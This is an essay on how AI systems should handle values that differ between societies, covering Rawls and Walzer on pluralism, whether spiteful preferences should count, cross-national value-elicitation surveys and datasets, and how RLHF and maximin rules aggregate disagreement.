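In *The Law of Peoples*, the philosopher John Rawls (1993) argues that liberal societies should accept a society that is not liberal as a member in good standing if it is peaceful, its own people regard its legal system as legitimate, and it honours basic human rights. Tyrannies and dictatorships fail this test. Rawls compares this toleration to that within a country, where citizens must respect one another's religions as long as the believers accept fair terms for living together. Although he invented the veil of ignorance, he did not use it to design one set of institutions for the whole world.

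Rawls uses the veil of ignorance in two stages. First, citizens of a liberal democracy choose principles for their own institutions, and then representatives of peoples choose principles for relations between societies. Rawls leaves the strongest egalitarian requirements out of the second stage, including the "difference principle", which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. A people may therefore divide its common funds by a rule that liberals elsewhere consider unfair.

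Rawls later illustrated this with Kazanistan, an imaginary Islamic country. Only Muslims can hold high office, but people of other faiths may worship freely, and the rulers must consult every group and answer its objections. Rawls did not consider Kazanistan fully just, but he argued that outsiders who forced it to become liberal would show contempt for its people and might stifle reforms they would have made themselves. Some critics think this excuses too much oppression. A non-Muslim barred from high office in Kazanistan might well prefer a rule from another society.

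Michael Walzer reached a similar conclusion about distribution with a different argument. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he separates a "thin" morality that cultures share from the "thick" moralities that belong to particular histories and ways of life. According to RealClearBooks' *Defending Liberalism through 'Thick and Thin'* (2019), a review of Walzer's argument, the thin part includes objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor. The main questions of distributive justice belong to the thick part. Walzer treats thin morality as a set of features that recur in many thick moralities, not as a foundation on which each culture builds.

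Walzer's best-known example is a march in Prague in 1989, where people carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Television viewers abroad understood the signs at once and could support the marchers. But when Czechs came to design a health service, they would argue from their own history and would not expect other countries to copy the result. Dividing a common fund is much more like designing a health service than protesting against a tyrant, so on Walzer's view it is mostly a local matter.

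Both philosophers assume that a people has its own understanding of justice, but this assumption fits the evidence on fairness poorly. Americans include egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians, so there is no single American view of sharing for an outsider to respect. It is also unclear which groups should count as peoples. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* reports that Walzer found "no single rule" for the self-determination of nations, ethnic groups and religious communities.

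### Relativism and pluralism

Rawls and Walzer are pluralists about justice, not relativists. They think several different rules can meet a common standard, whereas a relativist holds that no common standard could make one society's rule better than another's.

Suppose a city has a rule that members of an ethnic minority get nothing from its fund, whatever they contribute. A relativist can say that the rule is wrong by some other city's standards, but not that it is simply wrong. A pluralist can reject the rule and still accept both a city that divides its fund equally and one that pays people in proportion to their contributions.

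Relativism gives a society no protection against having another society's rules imposed on it. If imposing HCRM on Greece were right by British standards, a relativist would have no shared standard by which to object. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Morality* (1972) that people who derive a universal duty of non-interference from relativism contradict themselves. The case against exporting HCRM rests instead on the principle, supposed to hold everywhere, that people should have a say in the rules they live under.

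The 16 cities differed in how people behaved, which doesn't establish relativism either. People with the same idea of fairness may behave differently if some of them expect strangers to cheat. Worldwide agreement wouldn't prove that a standard is correct, since whole societies have accepted serious injustices.

Gabriel favors a pluralist approach in which AI could follow the principles of justice each society endorses, but only within limits, because some practices are oppressive even where they are popular. Gabriel gives two further reasons for seeking global principles. Groups with decent but different moral views often come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet.

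These reasons are weaker for a sharing rule, because Athens and London can each divide their own fund without affecting the other. They apply when the public good crosses borders. If Greece and Britain paid into one fund to slow climate change, they would need one rule for it, and both would have an equal claim to help choose it.

### Should a wish to punish contributors count?

Most players in Muscat punished antisocially at least once. A designer who wants to respect local preferences has to decide whether to respect a preference for antisocial punishment.

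The economist John Harsanyi thought that moral judgements should rest on people's preferences, but in a 1977 essay he excluded antisocial ones, those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He still counted the people who hold them. The game shows why a utilitarian might want this exception. Each deduction point destroys 4 tokens, but if the punisher enjoys the target's loss as much as receiving 5, total satisfaction rises by the equivalent of 1 token, and a utilitarian who counts every satisfaction has to approve. Harsanyi argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require anyone to help one person hurt another.

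*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) raises the same problem for any theory based only on how far people get what they want. Such a theory can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism. "Laundering" means removing objectionable preferences before adding up the rest.

It is difficult to remove only the antisocial preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) groups antisocial and altruistic preferences together. Both concern what happens to other people, so a filter that removed all such preferences would discard generosity along with spite.

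A narrower filter has to identify motives, which can't be inferred from a deduction point alone. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi also excludes mistaken preferences, such as a pneumonia patient's wish for a medicine that doesn't work. He argues that informed preferences should count, meaning those people would have if they knew and used all the relevant facts. On this account, a player who punishes a contributor out of resentment has an antisocial preference, and one who wrongly expects the contributor to attack next has a mistaken preference. A player who hopes to push the contributor's gift even higher may have neither, although all three assign the same point. Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe informed preferences directly.

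HCRM's training already included a filter of this kind, whether or not the researchers intended one. The virtual voters considered only their own payouts, so they could neither oppose a rule for rewarding a generous neighbour nor support one out of kindness. HCMD-zero's voting model could consider all four players' payouts, so both envy and kindness could affect its votes. If researchers retrained the two systems in Muscat, the same resentful players could therefore have a different influence on each result.

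Another worry is that some preferences harm the people who hold them. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than others. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive. A poor tail player who has never received a fair share might vote for a rule that pays tail players badly. For this reason, Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well people live by what they are able to do and be, such as stay healthy, get an education and take part in politics, rather than by how satisfied they say they are.

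Chinese respondents might accept inequality due to luck because they have adapted to an unequal society or because they hold a considered view about fate and fairness. Their survey answers would be the same in either case. Assuming adaptation is risky because it gives outsiders a reason to disregard the people who already have the least influence. It would be better to let people live under several rules and then ask them again. If they change their minds, they may have preferred the earlier rule only because they had known no other. The DeepMind experiment had a weak version of this safeguard, since players spent ten rounds under each rule before voting.

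An outside designer who decides which preferences count is taking a side. Suppose 46 of 100 people vote for HCRM and 54 vote against it. If the designer discards ten opposing votes as spiteful, HCRM wins with 46 of 90, or 51%. The designer can then claim only that most people whose preferences the designer approves of prefer the rule, not that the population does. Koster and colleagues did not check whether any British or American players voted out of spite, so screening only the voters in Muscat would hold them to a stricter standard.

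Counting every preference isn't neutral either. If a majority wants to take money from people who contribute, a designer who complies sides with the majority against the contributors. It is better to restrict the options rather than the voters. A city could forbid fines on people who contribute more than average, as many constitutions forbid confiscation, and then count every vote on the remaining rules. The city wouldn't have to guess at voters' motives, and residents could debate the restriction openly. The student groups at Brown restricted punishment in much the same way.

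### Imposed, offered or refitted

An outside body could apply HCRM in Athens as it is, residents could vote on it, or researchers could retrain it on Athenian players and apply the result without a vote. Whether the rule would be legitimate depends on which view of authority is correct.

| What a legitimate rule requires | Imposed unchanged | Offered unchanged and adopted by vote | Refitted on local data, no vote |
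|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | Legitimate if it works in Athens | Legitimate if it works in Athens | Legitimate if it works, which is more likely |
| A good fit with residents' preferences | Unknown until somebody tests it | The vote is evidence of a good fit | Probably legitimate if the players resemble the residents |
| A fair say for residents | Not legitimate | Legitimate if the vote was fair | Not legitimate |

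Only good results could justify imposing the rule on Athenians before anyone has tested whether it suits them. But even if historians agreed that the French armies' reforms had made German towns richer, that alone would not give the armies a right to impose them. The existing rule may be no more legitimate. If a dictator chose it, residents had no say in it either, and refusing to interfere leaves them under it. But replacing it with another rule they didn't choose still gives them no say. On Rawls's account, outsiders would have stronger grounds to act if the existing rule violated basic human rights, and most bad sharing rules don't.

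If residents adopt HCRM in a fair vote, its foreign origin no longer matters much. Whether the vote is fair depends partly on who writes the ballot, for example when 100 residents already have a customary way of dividing the fund.

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Local custom | HCRM | Equal division |
| 35 | HCRM | Local custom | Equal division |
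| 25 | Equal division | Local custom | HCRM |

If the ballot offers only HCRM and equal division, HCRM wins by 75 votes to 25. Yet 65 of the 100 residents prefer their own custom to HCRM. An outsider who chooses the options can therefore obtain a large majority, with everyone voting honestly, for a rule that most residents would have rejected in favour of their own custom. Residents need to be able to add options, and to repeal the rule if it disappoints them.

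Voting is not culturally neutral. According to the RealClearBooks review, Walzer argued that common procedures for discussion are not universal either. In Kazanistan, people take part in decisions through groups that the rulers must consult, rather than through one vote per person. A society might legitimately accept or reject HCRM through this kind of consultation if leaders consult residents and not only one another, and if every group, including the poorest, can object and get an answer.

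Refitting the rule may make it suit Athenians better, but researchers don't get people's permission by observing how they play. Most residents would never take part in the training games, and the researchers would still design the training.

Refitting a rule to a society also adapts it to the local balance of power. HCRM could not take too much from head players, because real head players contribute less when a rule pays them badly. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the fund large, but it gives better terms to people who can afford to withhold their money. In a city where the rich are quick to withhold contributions, a network trained on local data would probably learn to pay them more. That rule would fit residents' behavior, but they might not consider it fair.

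Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. Retraining the rule periodically would keep it up to date with people's behaviour but would not correct a mistake they all share.

The strongest procedure combines the two approaches. Researchers would retrain the rule on data from local players, explain it to residents, and put it to a vote alongside the original HCRM, the local custom and any other rule residents propose. The local data would help produce a good candidate, and the residents' vote would give the winning rule its authority.

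### The minorities who never agreed

This argument may seem to make almost every law illegitimate, because almost every law has opponents. Nearly half of the votes in HCRM's closest contest went against it, and most head players in unequal groups preferred the libertarian rule. These people never agreed to HCRM either, so if lack of agreement removes the rule's authority in Athens, it should also do so in London.

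The objection works against anyone who thinks that authority requires each person's consent. Some philosophers who hold this view accept that no existing state has a general right to obedience. But the objection doesn't work against the weaker requirement that everyone affected should have a fair say. Players who opposed HCRM had the same vote as those who supported it, while Athenians had no vote. Because each vote worked as a lottery, even a lone opponent of HCRM had some chance of getting the other rule.

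This reply also limits HCRM's authority in Britain. Britons who never played the game had no more say in the rule than Athenians did. The players' votes could at most authorise it for the last four rounds of their own game, and using it to divide public money in Britain would need a separate decision by the British public or its representatives.

If a rule only has to suit the people it governs, national borders matter even less. In the experiments by Henrich and colleagues, most of the variation in punishment was between people in the same population. A student in Boston who views sharing the way most students in Athens do has the same objection to HCRM, and giving each country its own rule would not resolve it.

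An equal vote may also not protect people who always lose. Someone in the minority on one issue can usually hope to be in the majority on another, but the three tail players can outvote the head player whenever the group decides how to share. The minority protections that Koster and colleagues suggest could help, but somebody has to decide what they are. If outsiders write these protections for Athens, they need to justify doing so, just as they would need to justify imposing the sharing rule. Outsiders could reasonably insist on limits that nearly every society accepts, such as basic human rights, and leave the rest to Athenians.

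## Whose values do AI developers collect, and how do the answers differ by country?

Chatbot developers, like the designers of HCRM, have to decide whose preferences to use. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. Its developers then adjust the model, often by showing people several answers to the same request and training it towards the ones those people choose. Value elicitation means collecting judgements, votes or choices like these to set how an AI system behaves.

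The choices that developers collect may come from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares several public datasets. One that Anthropic released in 2022 contains about 169,000 comparisons, all in English. They came from 115 people, 28 of whom supplied most of them.

### Earlier efforts

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. They made about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most people favoured saving more lives and saving the young. The researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, and found a weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia. People in countries with a weaker rule of law were more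 forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Anyone could take part, and young, educated men did so more than others.

For the PRISM dataset (2024), Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The models' rankings depended partly on who rated them. But the USA and the UK supplied more than 40% of the participants, as Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL*, and only 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English.

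In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's version showed less social bias. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a similar exercise that OpenAI funded, with 500 people sampled to represent the US population. Because both projects covered only the US, neither could show how values differ between countries.

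### Everyday requests in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, first ran a survey in the USA, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country to match the national population in age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright, and picked the best of four short answers.

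One of the four answers was the default output of Meta's Llama model. For most requests, the other three differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Two of these three answers leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced.

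Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but their distribution looked much the same across them. Zhang and colleagues suggest the countries were similar because the requests were not political. Inglehart and Welzel had derived their dimensions from questions on which countries differ, such as those about God, abortion and national pride.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their scores matched only 41% of people's.

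The contrast between varied people and uniform models is probably smaller than it looks, because each person's score is based on very few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they were evenly split. The main analysis excludes every request on which the participant picked the Llama answer. For a typical American, that leaves about three choices per dimension, so even people who chose at random would seem to differ a lot. The similarity between countries is more reliable, because an average over 3,000 people is precise.

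The omitted choices were much more common in some countries than in others. Americans picked the default Llama answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Choosing at random would give 25%. The researchers left these choices out because the Llama answer usually leaned the same way as one of the others, which would have skewed the scores. But the gap between 61% and 35% may matter more than the similar distributions to anyone asking whom a model's answers suit. Part of the gap may come from translation, since Llama wrote the answers in English and half of the Indian participants read them in Hindi.

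Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a dataset for training models. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. The researchers also changed how they produced the answers that people compared. Suppose a religious user tells a chatbot about a bereavement and would like an answer that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, the user can't show that preference by choosing one. Only 15% of sets included a traditional answer when models generated the four answers independently, compared with 60% when the researchers asked one model for four answers representing diverse values.

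They tested the effect of this by retraining two Llama models. With the usual answers, training barely moved the models towards any of the four values. With the more varied answers, they beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Another AI model made the choices in these tests, so the results show that a model can learn a preference when the options differ enough, but not that the preferences of Indians or Brazilians have changed a product.

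### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI collected views on its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the USA, ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 requests. OpenAI chose requests for which the best answer is a matter of opinion. Every participant had to be able to read English.

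A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges.

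The exercise changed the text of the policy, which affects a model only once OpenAI trains or instructs the model to follow it. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It looked for preferences that the whole group shared and left cultural divides to later research, so the results don't measure how much countries differ.

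The participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in *CoVal*. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version keeps at most four criteria per request that people rated highly and that don't conflict with each other.

One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short version of the criteria includes neither preference. It lists a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. It can easily omit a criterion that matters mainly to people in one region.

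In a follow-up, 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Both newcomers and original participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The criteria therefore predicted individual choices only modestly, but about as well for newcomers as for the people who had written them.

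### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that worked with Anthropic on the 2023 exercise, covers far more countries. Its Global Dialogues ask people online what they think of AI and why. Its report *How the World Lives with AI* counts seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, while its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds and more than 10,000 people.

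Across the rounds, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives, though only about 34% trusted the companies that make the chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

A measure from within the organisation gives a less flattering picture. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, divide the world's population into groups, for example by country, gender and age. If $p_i$ is group $i$'s share of the sample and $q_i$ its share of the population, the score is

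$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

A perfect match scores 1. If two countries have equal populations but 80% of a sample comes from one of them, the score is 0.7, because 30% of the sample would have to come from the other country instead.

| Groups compared | Average score over seven rounds |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
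| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The sample therefore has the right balance of men and women but not, for example, the right number of older women in each country. A sample of 1,000 is too small to fill every such group, and the best possible score on the last row is about 0.79. Even large surveys with random sampling score below 0.22 on that row if they leave out many countries. Hadfield and Konya also note that the score measures only who took part, not whether the participants in a group think like the rest of that group.

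The small rounds make it hard to compare countries. About 1,000 people spread over 60 countries is an average of 17 per country. If 36% of 17 randomly chosen people agree with a statement, the share of the whole country that agrees could plausibly be as much as 23 percentage points higher or lower.

Overall, 36% of people had felt at some point that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected the idea, while people in southern Europe were open to it.

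People in two regions can disagree about whether a chatbot seems conscious and still accept the same rule on privacy or fraud. Such splits therefore do not prove "that top-down, universal AI governance will fail", although the Collective Intelligence Project argues that they do. To show that a common rule would fail, researchers would have to ask people about the rule or observe them under it.

*Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, the AI company Cohere and several government bodies used the results to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The review says the organisation's evaluations influenced how developers tuned their models, but it doesn't identify a particular change.

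### Why one survey finds large differences and another finds few

Answers differ widely between countries on some questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 31% of people in the USA trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore. But these respondents were judging different governments, so the gap may not reflect different values.

Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Using the answers of 500 people, a simple statistical model predicted which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) a person came from with 89% accuracy, compared with 20% by guessing.

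This is compatible with wide disagreement inside each country, because many small differences between countries add up. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to each of 40 unrelated questions. Country explains only 4% of the variation in answers to any one question, so it is a poor guide to what a person thinks about a particular issue. Yet someone who counts a person's yes answers can identify the country about 90% of the time.

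### Adapting a model to a country

AI laboratories have begun to adapt their models to individual countries, but not mainly based on these surveys. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI published the principles behind this work in February 2026 and presents localisation as a way for countries to adapt a global model instead of building their own.

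Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports talks about a separate version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would still offer the global version there, but planned to restrict content that Emirati law prohibits and to tell users when it did so. The local values come from a curriculum in Estonia and from the law in the Emirates, and either source may differ from what a sample of residents would choose.

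Building a separate model for a region doesn't guarantee that it will reflect local values. Agarwal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that regional models can be fluent in a local language and still reflect American values.

PLURAL tried to train national values into a model directly. Language models used a real respondent's survey answers to write everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the answers and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 examples based on 2,000 people in 20 countries. PLURAL then trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries.

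The test compared each version with the country's profile in GLOBE, an older study of managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India). Training on Community Alignment instead helped moderately for India but not for Brazil.

The five versions were still very similar. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, or 30% with a different training method. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moving the model closer to all five countries at once.

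Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Japan and Brazil whether the retrained or the original model's answer was more typical of values commonly held in the country. The estimated chance of choosing the retrained model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though they could not distinguish the Brazilian result from an even split. The question did not ask which answer people wanted, so they could have chosen a stereotyped one. The researchers acknowledge that the line between representing a culture and stereotyping it is unclear.

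### Asking a language model instead of people

Surveys and experiments are expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the part of the people they want to study. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) tries this for six small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Tsimané. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

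The researchers searched the web for descriptions of each society and had a language model condense them into a cultural profile. They told ChatGPT 3.5 to answer as a typical member of that society. These "synthetic cultural agents" played the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide the money. The agents answered yes or no to splits from 0% to 100%, and the researchers repeated each decision 100 times.

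The differences between societies' agents were consistent with field research. Agents for the Machiguenga and the Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, behaved more selfishly than agents for the Aché, who share food widely. But the match was only qualitative, and the agents consistently rejected more ultimatum offers than real people had.

Even the qualitative match is weak evidence. Researchers had already published ultimatum results for five of the six societies, so the model's training data may have included the findings it seemed to predict. The sixth, the Yanomami, had no experimental data for comparison. González Bonorino and colleagues say the best test would be to run the agents before anyone runs the experiment in the field. They also note that most of their sources were by Western writers, so the profiles describe how outsiders see these societies.

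The hundred repetitions all start from one profile of a typical member and differ only through randomness in the model, so they don't represent a hundred different people. Real populations contain different types of people, such as the types of punisher in each of the 16 cities.

Other evidence suggests that models understate variety. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warn that language models standing in for human participants can misportray identity groups and make their members seem too alike. A related problem occurred in PLURAL, where variation between the five versions fell and the countries became too alike.

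A mechanism trained on such stand-ins would inherit their errors. In an invented example, real people playing an ultimatum game over 100 coins accept an offer of 20 coins 90% of the time and always accept 50. A proposer who offers 20 keeps 72 coins on average, compared with 50 for an even split. If the stand-ins accept 20 only half the time, that offer earns the proposer an average of 40 coins, so a program trained on them would learn to offer 50. When playing with real people, it would then earn 22 fewer coins per game on average than if it had offered 20.

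Stand-ins that vary less than real people would also distort votes. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer rule A and 45 prefer rule B. If every stand-in votes as the typical person would, A gets all 100 votes. Training a network to win those votes would not reward it for making its rule more acceptable to the 45 who prefer B.

The virtual players used to develop HCRM were also imitations, but they learned from real games, and the researchers tested each new rule on people. Language models could still suggest rules for a first trial if researchers then test those rules on people too. The Collective Intelligence Project has begun to check how well models predict the answers that different groups gave in Global Dialogues. The samples limit these checks because they have the least data from the places where researchers would most like a substitute for human respondents.

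### Language, access and money

Comparing countries usually means comparing text in different languages. Zhang and colleagues hired professional translators and dropped a few requests that made no sense in other countries, such as how to do well on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Language can also change what a model appears to value. When they asked a Llama model to write an introduction to an essay about Wikipedia, the English version mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while the Hindi version stressed free access and saving time.

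If Indians reading Hindi and Americans reading English prefer different answers, the cause could be the people or the wording. Participants in India chose their own language, so comparing the two language groups there can't show which it is. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning bilingual people to a language. OpenAI avoided translating its requests by requiring everyone to read English, but people who read English well are unusual in many countries.

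Recruitment causes a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which also supplied many of HCRM's voters, and could not find enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. As a result, nobody from those countries judged the models trained to represent them. The participants were disproportionately young and male. Researchers can give more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, but only if some members of those groups took part.

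Finally, these projects mostly record what people say they prefer, without requiring them to give anything up for it. Such answers may predict behaviour in games poorly, as the mismatch between views on fairness and punishment in Turkey suggested.

Paying people for their answers helps only partly. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the USA how socially appropriate various decisions about dividing money were. Participants earned a bonus if they picked the most common answer. The bonus rewards them for correctly judging what others consider appropriate, but it doesn't show how they would act with their own money.

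Participants rated divisions in the dictator game as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. They also considered it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer in the ultimatum game than a person's. HCRM might therefore have won fewer votes, even in the UK and the USA, if players had known that an AI had designed it.

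## How should an AI system treat values that differ between societies?

Even with a perfect survey of every country, developers would have to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's differing preferences into one decision. Different rules can produce different decisions from the same survey answers.

In a hypothetical example, the residents of two equally sized societies, North and South, say which of three rules for dividing a common fund they would approve of.

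| Sharing rule | Approval in North | Approval in South | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 35% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Y | 20% | 65% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Z (a compromise) | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A designer who pools everyone's answers picks X, which has the highest average. A designer who looks at the least satisfied society picks Z, which has the highest minimum. A designer who allows separate rules gives X to North and Y to South, so 72.5% of people approve of the rule they live under.

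Separate rules do much better on these numbers. Whether that is enough to justify choosing them depends on who the other 27.5% are and whether North and South can keep separate funds in practice.

### Pooling everyone's answers

Pooling gives every person the same weight, wherever they live, but the result depends on recruitment. If 90% of the sample comes from North, X appears to have 75.5% approval, and its lead over Z grows from 2.5 points to 20.5. If 90% comes from South, Y wins with 60.5%. X comes first when North supplies more than about 44% of the sample, Y when it supplies less than about 22%, and Z in between. Whoever controls recruitment can therefore determine which of the three rules wins without changing anyone's answers.

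Developers can correct for this if they know where respondents live. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers would then simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings using a rule they had chosen openly. The predictions could misrepresent people, as other artificial respondents do, but everyone could see how the ratings were weighted.

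Even with fair weights, there is still a choice of rule for combining people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. They give an example in which three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner from the same 23 ballots on three options.

### What standard chatbot training does with disagreement

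In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores each answer to predict such choices. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Developers seldom hold an explicit vote, but the usual formula for the chance that someone prefers one answer to another has the same form as the one for HCRM's virtual voters, except that it uses the difference between two scores instead of two payouts.

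Each answer gets a single score, even if people in North and South disagree about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the respondent's country. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

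*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward model ranks answers by their actual average win rates if it has unlimited training data and can score every answer independently. Training settles where each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Real reward models only approximate these conditions, and the paper describes cases in which a restricted model scores one answer below another even though everybody prefers the first.

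Approval figures don't determine a Borda count, because they don't show how people rank the options. These rankings are one possibility that fits the figures for North and South combined:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of all people |
|---|---|
| X, Z, Y | 52.5% |
| Y, Z, X | 32.5% |
| Z, Y, X | 10% |
| Z, X, Y | 5% |

X beats Z by 52.5% to 47.5% and Y by 57.5% to 42.5%, which gives it a Borda count of 55%. Z gets 47.5% against X but beats Y by 67.5% to 32.5%, so its Borda count is 57.5%. Preference learning would favour Z, although a majority prefers X to either alternative.

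A Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this helps compromises, but critics object that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This looks like data cleaning, but it changes the winner to X, because the reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule).

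Near-copies of an option can also change the result. If the options include four almost identical versions of Z, X has a Borda count of 53.5% and each version of Z has 53%, because most of each version's contests are draws against the other versions. Language models produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

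Preference learning also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of customers prefer the response that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. They also point out that respondents can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

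Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in predicted scores for this mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The method might similarly flag questions on which societies disagree, even if nobody recorded where the respondents lived. Developers would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

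### Protecting the least satisfied society

Maximin training aims to make the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues sorted respondents into groups with similar preferences, learned a reward model for each group, and trained a language model to raise the lowest group score.

They also proved that a single reward model must fall short of a group's preferences by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In a demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text. A small language model trained with one reward model wrote very positive text and ignored length. The minority lost out even though a review can easily be both short and positive.

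*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) argues that collecting feedback on a limited budget to maximise the average can leave some groups' needs unmet, even when the budget could have met everyone's.

North and South do have a conflict, and maximin settles it in favour of Z, which lowers average approval by 2.5 points. The loss can be much larger. If only 36% of people in each society approved of Z, maximin would still favour it over X, because 36% is more than 35%, even though average approval would fall from 57.5% to 36%. A milder approach is to choose the option with the highest product of the two societies' approval rates, a version of what economists call Nash welfare. With the original figures this also favours Z (0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, against 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28 for X), but it would rank Z below X if approval of Z were 36% in each society.

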